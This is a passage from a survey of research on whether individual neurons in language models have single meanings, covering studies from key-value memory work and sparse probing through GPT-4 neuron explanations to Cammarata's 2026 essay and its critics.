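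"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model with 65,536 feed-forward neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. The study picked 10 random neurons from each layer and computed their activations on every prefix of every training sentence, so "I love dogs" counts as three texts: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students then read the 25 texts that activated each neuron most and noted every pattern that appeared in at least three of those texts.

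"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) reports at least one pattern, and 3.6 on average, in the texts that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. One neuron in the first layer responds to texts ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to texts that break off within a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. Up to layer 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. From layer 10, semantic patterns such as a shared topic became more common. Deleting the last word of a text changed the activations less in the upper layers, which suggests that neurons there respond to more than the last word.

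An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is evidence against the idea that each neuron has a single meaning, especially since the neurons were sampled at random, although a pattern is not the same as a meaning. The paper prints all 25 texts for one neuron in layer 5, and 21 of them end in "press", used in senses that include pressing a button, talking to the press and a wrestling move. The annotator recorded two patterns, the word "press" and the topic of news, although one could also say the neuron responds to a single word. Two of the other four texts end in "switched", which would have counted as another pattern if there had been a third. The average could therefore overstate or understate the number of meanings, and it covers only the strongest activations.

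The evidence that values predict the next word is weaker. Geva and colleagues took the token that each neuron promotes most and checked whether it was the next word in the text that activates the neuron most. Up to layer 10, the two almost never matched, and the match rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers. That is still far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, and the test is strict, since it uses one text and one token out of about 270,000. Some neurons predict the next word very well. One promotes "part", and "part" is the next word in 92% of its top 50 texts, as in "owing in large part".

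Even a neuron with a clear prediction rarely determines what its layer predicts. A typical text activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token the layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons. The memory account therefore supports separability in meaning for some neurons, but gives much less support for separability in effect. Judging by its title, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still defends this account.

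### Starting from a feature

Researchers can also start from a feature and search for the neurons that represent it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use a whole layer, so its success is weak evidence about individual neurons. In a 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited each probe to $k$ neurons and varied $k$ from 256 down to 1. If a probe with one neuron works well, the feature may have a dedicated neuron.

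Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion possible groups of three. For small groups, an algorithm can find the best one exactly. For larger groups, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included parts of speech, programming languages and facts about well-known people.

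Twenty-one of the features were pairs of words such as "social security", which mean something different together than apart. Many single neurons distinguished texts containing such a pair almost perfectly from texts containing only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, these neurons were polysemantic, like the three for "social security" described earlier, and only a combination of them identified the pair reliably.

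Word pairs are well suited to sharing neurons because only one pair can end at any given position. The model therefore never has to detect two pairs at once, and detecting two features at once was the main source of error in the toy models. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best of a set of random mixtures of its neurons, and the neurons predicted the word pairs better. This shows that the arrangement isn't just a rotation of the neuron axes. Each pair involves several neurons, but some neurons are more closely tied to it than an arbitrary direction would be.

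The best candidates for monosemantic neurons were those that track the context of a whole passage, like the French neuron described earlier. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model is active on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Another responds to US patent documents. Such contexts are important features because they affect the prediction of nearly every word in a passage, and in the toy models the important features got their own neurons.

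These neurons don't match their labels perfectly. Many of the code neurons are inactive in code comments, and the French neuron also responds to French names in other contexts. Gurnee and colleagues think the neurons are probably monosemantic but consider this extremely hard to prove, because it would require ruling out every rare feature that might also activate them.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every kind of feature. Only sufficiently large models had dedicated neurons for facts about people and for some contexts, while the representation of parts of speech and word pairs changed little with size. A feature can also split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, and a larger model separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the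 larger model, even though each neuron was more specific.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for interpretable neurons without choosing features in advance. They reasoned that a neuron is more likely to represent something meaningful if it appears again when the model is trained from different random weights, so they compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their initial weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most over 100 million tokens, and averaged the four correlations. They subtracted the average obtained with random mixtures of neurons and called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

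Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, compared with 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in a Pythia model. Most of these neurons had clear descriptions. Many respond to one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have neurons that respond to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to any token that follows a comma, to negation or to places in Canada.

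Many of them also have near duplicates within the same model, including 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text, so removing one duplicate may change little. But very few pairs had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that duplicates may respond to the same common features but different rare ones, in which case they would be polysemantic after all.

On the output side, they classified neurons by the distribution of their vocabulary scores. A neuron that acts on a small set of tokens has a few extreme scores and many close to zero, so its distribution has high kurtosis. For example, one neuron raises the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, most of which are years. Neurons that promote a set of tokens become more common from the middle of the model onwards, but in the last layers many more neurons suppress a set of tokens.

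The neurons that suppress years are, surprisingly, far more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues favour the explanation that several neurons estimate the probability of a year and the suppressing ones correct the others when they overshoot. If so, each neuron has a simple description, but predicting whether the model expects a year requires examining the whole group.

They count the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. They acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. Two models could also divide the same subject differently, with a neuron for French in one and a neuron for Romance languages in the other. Both neurons would be monosemantic, but their activations might not correlate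 strongly enough to count as universal, so the share of universal neurons isn't an estimate of the share of monosemantic ones.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked five GPT-2 models during training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Ablating them raised the loss significantly, so they matter to the model's predictions.

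### Neurons for tokens, for positions and for nothing

Voita and colleagues studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so the researchers did not need to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active. They called a neuron a token detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of a few tokens was present, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. This definition covers all of a neuron's activations in the sample, including the weak ones that a list of top examples leaves out.

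In the largest model, 5,351 of the roughly 2.4 million neurons (about 0.2%) are token detectors, including the "weather" neuron. Most respond to variants of a single word, and more than 80% push the residual stream away from the tokens that activate them. Each layer mostly covers different tokens from the layers below it, and together the detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens.

Many other neurons in the first half of these models were never active in a sample of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% were dead in this sense. This is surprising if superposition results from a shortage of neurons, but dead neurons may be a failure of training and not a sign that the layer has enough. A ReLU neuron that is never active receives no gradient, so training can't easily revive it. Some may also respond to patterns too rare to occur in the sample. The 350-million-parameter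 model, which applies normalisation after each layer instead of before it, had no dead neurons.

Voita and colleagues suggest that individual features can have their own neurons in early layers because there are relatively few words and short phrases to detect, whereas later layers handle too many fine-grained meanings for this. Gurnee and colleagues had concluded almost the opposite from the Pythia models, where they found the most superposition in the first quarter of the layers and dedicated neurons mainly in the middle. The two findings are compatible if early layers have dedicated neurons for some words and share the rest among many phrases. Neither team ran its test on the other's models, and model size may also play a part. The largest OPT model has almost ten times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model tested, and larger OPT models had more detectors for both words and phrases.

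Some neurons respond to a token's position regardless of the text's content. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons are each active in certain ranges of positions. Together they cover every position, and none of the ten is redundant. Their activation patterns are easy to describe, but their output vectors don't seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens. Voita and colleagues therefore doubt that the memory account applies to all neurons. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had no neurons with this repeating pattern and tracked position less precisely.

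### Neurons that regulate confidence

A neuron can also have an important effect without promoting any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, where it cannot influence any other layer. It has some of the largest weights in the model, but its vocabulary scores vary less than those of any other neuron. Training penalises large weights, so the neuron presumably does something useful.

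The neuron acts through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Suppose the part of the stream that affects the logits has length 3, and the neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length becomes $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. After normalisation, the part that affects the logits has length 3/5 instead of 1, so all differences between logits shrink by 40%. If two tokens had logits of 2 and 0, these become 1.2 and 0, and the probability of the first token falls from 88% to 77%. The neuron therefore makes the model less confident without changing the order of the tokens.

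To test this, Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron's activation to a series of fixed values and compared the results with those for 20 other neurons from the last two layers. Higher values made the predictions much less certain but mostly left the rank of the correct token unchanged. A neuron in the previous layer, whose output vector is nearly the opposite, made the predictions more certain. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons that reduce certainty *entropy neurons*, after the standard measure of uncertainty. In some cases, though, raising an entropy neuron's activation made the model more certain, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

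*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) confirms the role of normalisation in GPT-2 and Pythia models and describes a related type, *token frequency neurons*. When a model's predictions are uncertain, they tend to be closer to the tokens' overall frequencies, and these neurons adjust how close. Blocking only this adjustment reduced the neurons' effect on the loss, which supports the explanation.

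These neurons are neither clearly monosemantic nor clearly polysemantic. An entropy neuron has a describable function, but it doesn't represent a concept, and its effect depends on everything else in the residual stream. It would look unimportant if judged only by the tokens it promotes. The same is true of neurons that switch off attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that makes a head in layer 5 attend to the start of the text. Most heads get very little from that position, so attending to it leaves them with little to add to the residual stream.

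### Gated models

Most of these catalogues come from GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which have plain feed-forward layers. Later gated models also have language-specific neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) identified such neurons for 21 languages in Llama-3.1. They are concentrated in layers 17 to 28 and are most common in layers 27 and 28, whereas the context neurons in Pythia were mainly in the middle layers. Words in the target language also emerge in the late layers of Llama-3.1, so many of these neurons may help choose the output language rather than recognise the input language.

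Neurons also differ in what they do with the information that activates them. Token detectors in OPT usually suppress it, even in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models and found that neurons in the early-middle layers more often strengthen the direction they detect, while those in later layers tend more to weaken it. These results don't conflict, because they cover different sets of neurons, but the OPT detectors aren't representative of early neurons in general.

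In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used the vocabulary projection to split neurons into parts. They started with neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The typical neuron in this group had vocabulary scores with higher kurtosis than those of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. They concluded that high kurtosis is a sign of a single concept, and that a neuron without it might be a mixture of directions that do have it.

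To find these directions, their method takes a neuron's weight vector $w$ and rotates it to a new vector $v$ that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v),$$

where $z$ contains the vocabulary scores of $v$. The first term rewards high kurtosis, the cosine keeps $v$ close to the original neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The method then excludes the tokens that stand out in $v$ and starts again, 50 times per vector.

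One study tested 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Gemma-2-2B. It searched for 50 directions per neuron. A language model described each direction and wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. For 71% of the directions in layer 18 of Llama, the neuron was clearly more active on the matching texts, compared with 25% for a random baseline. In Gemma, the figure was about 46%. Many neurons therefore seem to respond to several identifiable things. But the method searches for 50 directions however many meanings the neuron has, and different directions can have related meanings, so the number of directions is a poor measure of how mixed a neuron is.

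### What the choice of neurons does to the evidence

A probe limited to one neuron picks the best of thousands for each feature, so it could find a clean French neuron even if only one in a thousand were clean. Similarly, the researchers chose word pairs where they expected superposition, so their tests were likely to turn up mixed neurons. Both kinds of neuron clearly exist, but examples selected this way can't show how common each kind is.

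The description of a neuron depends on which texts researchers examine. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It did very well at distinguishing titles from random tokens in the probe's test, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings. For the neuron that responds to "prime factors", they also checked the 20 highest activations in 10 billion tokens of text. Sixteen came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone relying on that list would have thought the neuron responded to German.

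Two of the studies avoid choosing neurons by hand, but neither shows what proportion of neurons have a single meaning. Geva and colleagues sampled neurons at random but looked only at their strongest activations. Voita and colleagues checked every neuron in the first half of their models, but only for words and short phrases, so a neuron that responded to all French text and nothing else would have failed their test. Estimating the proportion would require a random sample of neurons, texts from the full range of their activations, and a test that doesn't fix the kind of meaning in advance.

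## Surveys: how many neurons have a single meaning

Geva and colleagues had graduate students annotate 160 neurons. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 307,200, so surveying all of them requires a faster method. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to annotate the neurons instead.

### Explain, simulate, score

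GPT-4 first reads a few short passages that strongly activate a neuron. Each token comes with the neuron's activation on it, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, such as "the word 'weather'".

A good explanation should allow someone to predict the neuron's activations on new text. In the next step, which Bills and colleagues call simulation, GPT-4 therefore gets the explanation and some new passages without activations, and estimates the activation on every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s_t$ and the real activations $h_t$ across all tokens $t$:

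$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(h_t - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (h_t - \bar{h})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{h}$ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the simulated and real activations rise and fall exactly in proportion, and a score of 0 means that there is no such relationship. Suppose the explanation is "the word 'weather'" and the test passage has five tokens:

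| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| weather | 8 | 10 |
| in | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo | 2 | 0 |
| changed | 0 | 0 |

The score is 0.97, although the explanation misses the neuron's weak response to "Oslo". Strong activations dominate the correlation, so an explanation can score well without covering the weak ones.

### What the 1.7% counts

Bills and colleagues reported that 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, or 1.7%, had explanations that scored above 0.7. Later writers often quote this figure as the share of the model's neurons that anyone could interpret in 2023.

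The figure depends on the test passages. By default, half of them came from the neuron's strongest activations and half were random. With random passages only, 732 neurons (0.2%) scored above 0.7. Random text contains few strong activations, so a high score requires simulating more of the weak ones correctly.

Neither figure is a count of monosemantic neurons. A correlation of 0.7 means the explanation accounts for about half the variance in the activations, since 0.7² is 0.49. Suppose a neuron is equally active on two unrelated words that are equally rare. An explanation that mentions only one of them would score about 0.71 on a large sample of random text, so the neuron would pass even though GPT-4 had missed half of what it responds to. An explanation that listed both words would score higher, but the neuron would still have two meanings.

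A low score is just as ambiguous, because the neuron may have no single meaning, or GPT-4 may have missed the meaning, or understood it but misjudged how strongly each token activates the neuron. Bills and colleagues also had human contractors write explanations, and those scored poorly in absolute terms too. The 1.7% is therefore best read as the share of neurons for which GPT-4, in 2023, could write an explanation that another copy of GPT-4 could use to predict the neuron's activations.

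### Explanations that fail closer tests

An explanation can also fit the texts it came from and fail elsewhere. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described this problem in BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). For each neuron, they collected the sentences that activated it most in each of several datasets. The sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious pattern, but those from another dataset could share a different pattern for the same neuron.

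They gave two reasons for the illusion. Any one collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so it may contain only some of the things a neuron responds to. BERT also represents similar sentences by similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. The illusion also appeared for linear combinations of neurons, so studying other directions instead of individual neurons doesn't by itself avoid it.

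Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons more strictly. They first treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that refer to a concept and on no others. The explanation "years" has low precision if the neuron stays inactive on many years, and low recall if the neuron is also active on prices. They then treated each explanation as a causal claim. If a neuron carries the information that a text mentions a year, changing its activation should change how the model handles years.

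Even the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The errors of precision and recall show directly that the explanations were wrong or incomplete. The causal failures are harder to interpret, because changing a neuron that has near duplicates can make little difference even if its explanation is correct. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) cite both kinds of error when they warn that the labels a language model wrote for their own groups of neurons may be inaccurate or too broad.

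### Better explainers, and the side they leave out

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, extended automated description to a gated model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained smaller open models to write explanations and simulate activations, which made it practical to cover all 458,752 neurons. They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as gated neurons require.

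These descriptions still cover only what activates a neuron, so they can miss its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in layer 28 that pushes the model towards "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the fourth Gospel's author. The automated description from Choi and colleagues doesn't mention "John". The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. Looking up the tokens that the unreversed vector promotes would therefore miss "John" as well.

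This neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, since password cracking has nothing to do with the Gospels, but its output has a single effect, which is to make "John" more likely as the next word. Whether it is separable in meaning depends on whether "texts in which John comes next" counts as a single kind of input. That description is accurate, but it uses the neuron's output to define what its inputs have in common.

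Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers should give more weight to a neuron's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a share of cases, not neurons. Because a neuron adds multiples of a single vector, the low figure means that these vectors rarely mix concepts. It doesn't measure how many unrelated inputs lead a neuron to make the same contribution, so the neurons could still be polysemantic in the older sense, which concerns what they respond to.

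### The cat-and-car neuron

The most optimistic recent survey is Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. Cammarata, who helped produce the 2023 figure, argues that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. He had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability products. He presents the text as an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

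In 2020, Cammarata, Chris Olah and others presented neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1 as a textbook example of polysemanticity because it responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* also lists fox faces and V-shaped flames.

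These extra cases are good evidence for the new reading. If the network had stored "cat" and "car" on one neuron merely because they rarely appear together, there would be no reason for a pool table to activate it too. But the neuron could also respond to cats and cars as such, even if they share a shape. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects both, and that the V shape is the feature underlying them. One could test how much the shape explains by comparing the neuron's response to a bare V with its responses to a cat's face and to a car photographed from an angle that hides the V.

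According to Cammarata, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this type, each detecting a pose that dogs, cars and other objects can share. He suggests describing these neurons without nouns for groups of objects. The researchers who first studied the cat-and-car neuron looked for objects because the network's task was to name them.

Cammarata also no longer accepts that the circuit he and Olah presented in 2020 is an example of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, much as the hypothetical car detector of Black and colleagues adds up two mixed neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. He had seen only one such circuit, and to his knowledge nobody has published another.

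This removes an influential example of superposition, but there is other evidence for it. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in a language model whose summed activations identify the phrase "social security." They didn't show that later layers use this sum, so Cammarata's question applies to their example as well.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's alternative explanation for most of the remaining mixtures is *recursive generalisation*. During training, a neuron first detects one thing, then also detects related things, and can go on to detect things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that the network had combined a letter pair with an unrelated phrase.

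The toy models predict that polysemantic neurons combine unrelated features, whereas recursive generalisation should combine related ones. Lasy and colleagues found that the experts they examined were less mixed than expected by chance. This fits the second prediction better, although experts are much larger units than neurons.

It is hard to decide what counts as related. "Do it yourself" is two steps away from "iy", and enough steps can connect almost any two things. Cammarata's best safeguard is to follow neurons through training. If "iy" appears before "diy" and "diy" before the full phrase, the connection is more than an explanation invented to fit the finished neuron. He reports seeing this pattern everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1.

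Some connections are also easy to verify. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his AI newsletter thezvi, quotes Cammarata's description of a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. The characters turned out to be an encoding of words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". A researcher who didn't decode the strings would have counted this neuron as an arbitrary mixture. Other neurons are harder to check. Cammarata describes one as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. This may be right, but a reader who looks at a page of examples for long enough could also imagine a pattern this specific.

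### The new counts

Cammarata has surveyed neurons in two language models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he and his AI tools examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about four percentage points, so sampling error can explain little of the difference from 1.7%.

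For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, Cammarata gives these estimates:

| Share of neuron poles | Judgement |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

He calls the audits behind these numbers preliminary and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He contrasts these results with two from 2023. One is the 1.7%, which he says came from the OpenAI project's most generous measure. The other is from Bricken and colleagues, who had human raters score neurons on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The model they studied had only one layer, so it is a poor guide to neurons in large models.

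The figures for Qwen3-32B are percentages of poles, not neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, each pole has one main job in 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two poles may concern different subjects. It is reasonable to treat the poles as separate units, since a neuron is never at both at once, but anyone who wants to remove a whole neuron needs to know about both. GPT-2 XL's neurons have essentially one pole, so the 70% for that model and the 90% for Qwen3-32B are percentages of different units.

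Cammarata gives several reasons the percentages could change. One of his automated tools overstated the number of unrelated jobs because it considered only the text before a token. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have some unrelated activations, but in many of these it was detecting that "boat" came next. Counting this as part of the same job raises the share of clean neurons. The percentages also depend on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing. In the small sets he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of strong activations aren't arbitrary mixtures.

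He doesn't think a single score matters much, and says he kept the numbers because early readers felt lost without them. He thinks it is more important to ask why things share a neuron. But the proportion matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to study neurons at all, because a method that works on 90% of poles is far more useful than one that works on a hand-picked few.

### How weak an activation should count

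The main reason these counts disagree is that they include different amounts of each neuron's activation range. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Including weak activations makes both neurons look broader, although he thinks it rarely adds unrelated things.

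Researchers commonly set the activation threshold either at a percentile, such as the top 1% of activations, or at a fraction of the neuron's maximum, such as half. The two methods give very different results for a neuron with a rare subject. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to 100 tokens in a million and is close to zero otherwise. The top 1% contains 10,000 tokens, 99% of which are unrelated to its subject, so the neuron looks incoherent. A threshold at half its maximum would include only tokens from the 100. For this reason, Cammarata opposes a standard threshold for all neurons and prefers to use each neuron's own activation range.

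But ignoring weak activations can also make a neuron with several meanings look as if it has only one, as it would in the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues. This matters only if the rest of the model uses the weak activations, and we can't find that out by reading texts.

### From meanings to modes

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. The paper, from Goodfire, appeared on 10 November 2026, and Cammarata is a co-author. They considered three ways neurons could have turned out to be unsuitable units. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might be strongly active on inputs too varied for a short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict their activations.

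Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the experts on each forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile on the positive side and below the 3rd on the negative side. This supports the decision to focus on strong activations. However, a small rise in average loss can hide larger damage on rare inputs, where one would expect the minor features of a mixed neuron to matter.

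They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation in each case and how later neurons use its output, instead of asking whether the texts that activate it look similar. They grouped cases with similar patterns into *modes*. Texts that look unrelated to a reader can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest had only a few. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

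This makes the count depend less on whether a reader can think of a connection. Tigges and colleagues also compared the neurons with random directions, which is the right kind of control because we would learn nothing about neurons from a procedure that found few modes in everything. But grouping also requires deciding how similar two patterns have to be. A loose threshold merges Colorado and tornadoes into one mode, and a strict one splits even a neuron with one clear meaning into many.

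Tigges and colleagues are more cautious about single meanings than the essay is. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions that a short description can cover. A description with two or three parts counts as a success by this standard.

### Testing the new descriptions

AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons, whereas GPT-4 had worked from a fixed set of passages in 2023. Tigges and colleagues tested the results in three main ways.

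In the detection test, a judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages were random text. If half of the passages activated the neuron, the judge missed at most 10% of those on average, even if all its mistakes were misses, so the descriptions cover most of the activating passages in the test.

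High accuracy on this test doesn't guarantee that a description is precise, because random text is usually easy to tell apart from text about a neuron's subject. A description as broad as "American politics" would distinguish most passages about Trump from random ones. The problem is worse when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds. In 10,000 passages, the judge would pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of its picks would be correct. Huang and colleagues asked for precision across all inputs, which is a harder standard.

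The simulation test is stricter because it involves the model's own behaviour. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with ones the judge had simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. A description that captured the topic but not the strength of the activations would score lower. Unlike the correlation used in 2023, this measure gives most weight to the activations that matter to the model's output.

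For the last test, a model used the descriptions to write new text. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions aren't a case of the illusion Bolukbasi and colleagues found, because a pattern that existed only in one dataset should fail on text written from scratch. But it doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning. If a neuron responded to both Colorado and tornadoes, text written from a description that mentioned only Colorado could still activate it very strongly.

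### What counts as one meaning

The essay attracted attention well beyond interpretability research. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, said the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, though he warned in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about the consequences. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Evžen Wybitul said the most enthusiastic people were OpenAI staff outside the field, while interpretability researchers, including OpenAI's Leo Gao, thought the work was merely fine.

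Mowshowitz himself thinks the work is a solid contribution, but objects that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. The differences are considerable:

| | Model | What was counted | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | Explanation scores above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | Judged to have one main meaning | About 70% |
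| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles | Judged to have one main job | About 90% |

Two of the results are for the same model, GPT-2 XL. In a random sample of 500 of its neurons, we would expect eight or nine to have scored above 0.7 in 2023, while Cammarata now finds a main meaning in about 350. Some of the increase must come from better explainers and some from the change of criterion. Writing new explanations for the 500 neurons and scoring them by the 2023 method would show how much each contributed.

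Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised the most important objection to these counts. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but said that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The examples do rely on different criteria for a single meaning. The cat-and-car neuron has one meaning because its inputs have a shape in common, the "iy" neuron because each of its meanings grew out of an earlier one, and the *Titanic* neuron partly because of the word that comes next. Each criterion is reasonable, but a survey that accepts whichever one applies will find more single meanings than a survey that chooses one in advance. Cammarata has written that polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron. He could reply that networks don't organise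 concepts the way people do, so a fixed human criterion will misclassify neurons that the network uses consistently.

Both sides could agree on the facts about the "iy" neuron and still disagree about whether to count it as having a single meaning. The neuron's history explains why the network combines "iy" and "do it yourself" in one neuron. But someone who wants to switch off a single ability has to treat them as two things, because removing the neuron affects both. The definition used so far says a neuron is separable in meaning only if it responds to a single kind of input. The "iy" neuron doesn't meet that definition unless its history is accepted as a reason to treat its inputs as one kind.

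Other critics doubt that the counts matter much, even if they are right. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Potts worked with Huang on the 2023 test of GPT-4's explanations. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how millions of neurons work together. Nanda also worries about what neurons do in combination, which matters for any use of separable neurons in safety.

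Cammarata published a follow-up in response to the online discussion, and the companion study has since added measurements to an essay that relied mostly on examples. But that study also has authors from Goodfire, which has a financial interest in the answer. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with it. Shone and Dunlap, who work outside Goodfire, also found neurons more readable than earlier research had suggested, but they measured what neurons contribute and didn't repeat Cammarata's count.

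## Comparisons with learned features: sparse autoencoders and transcoders

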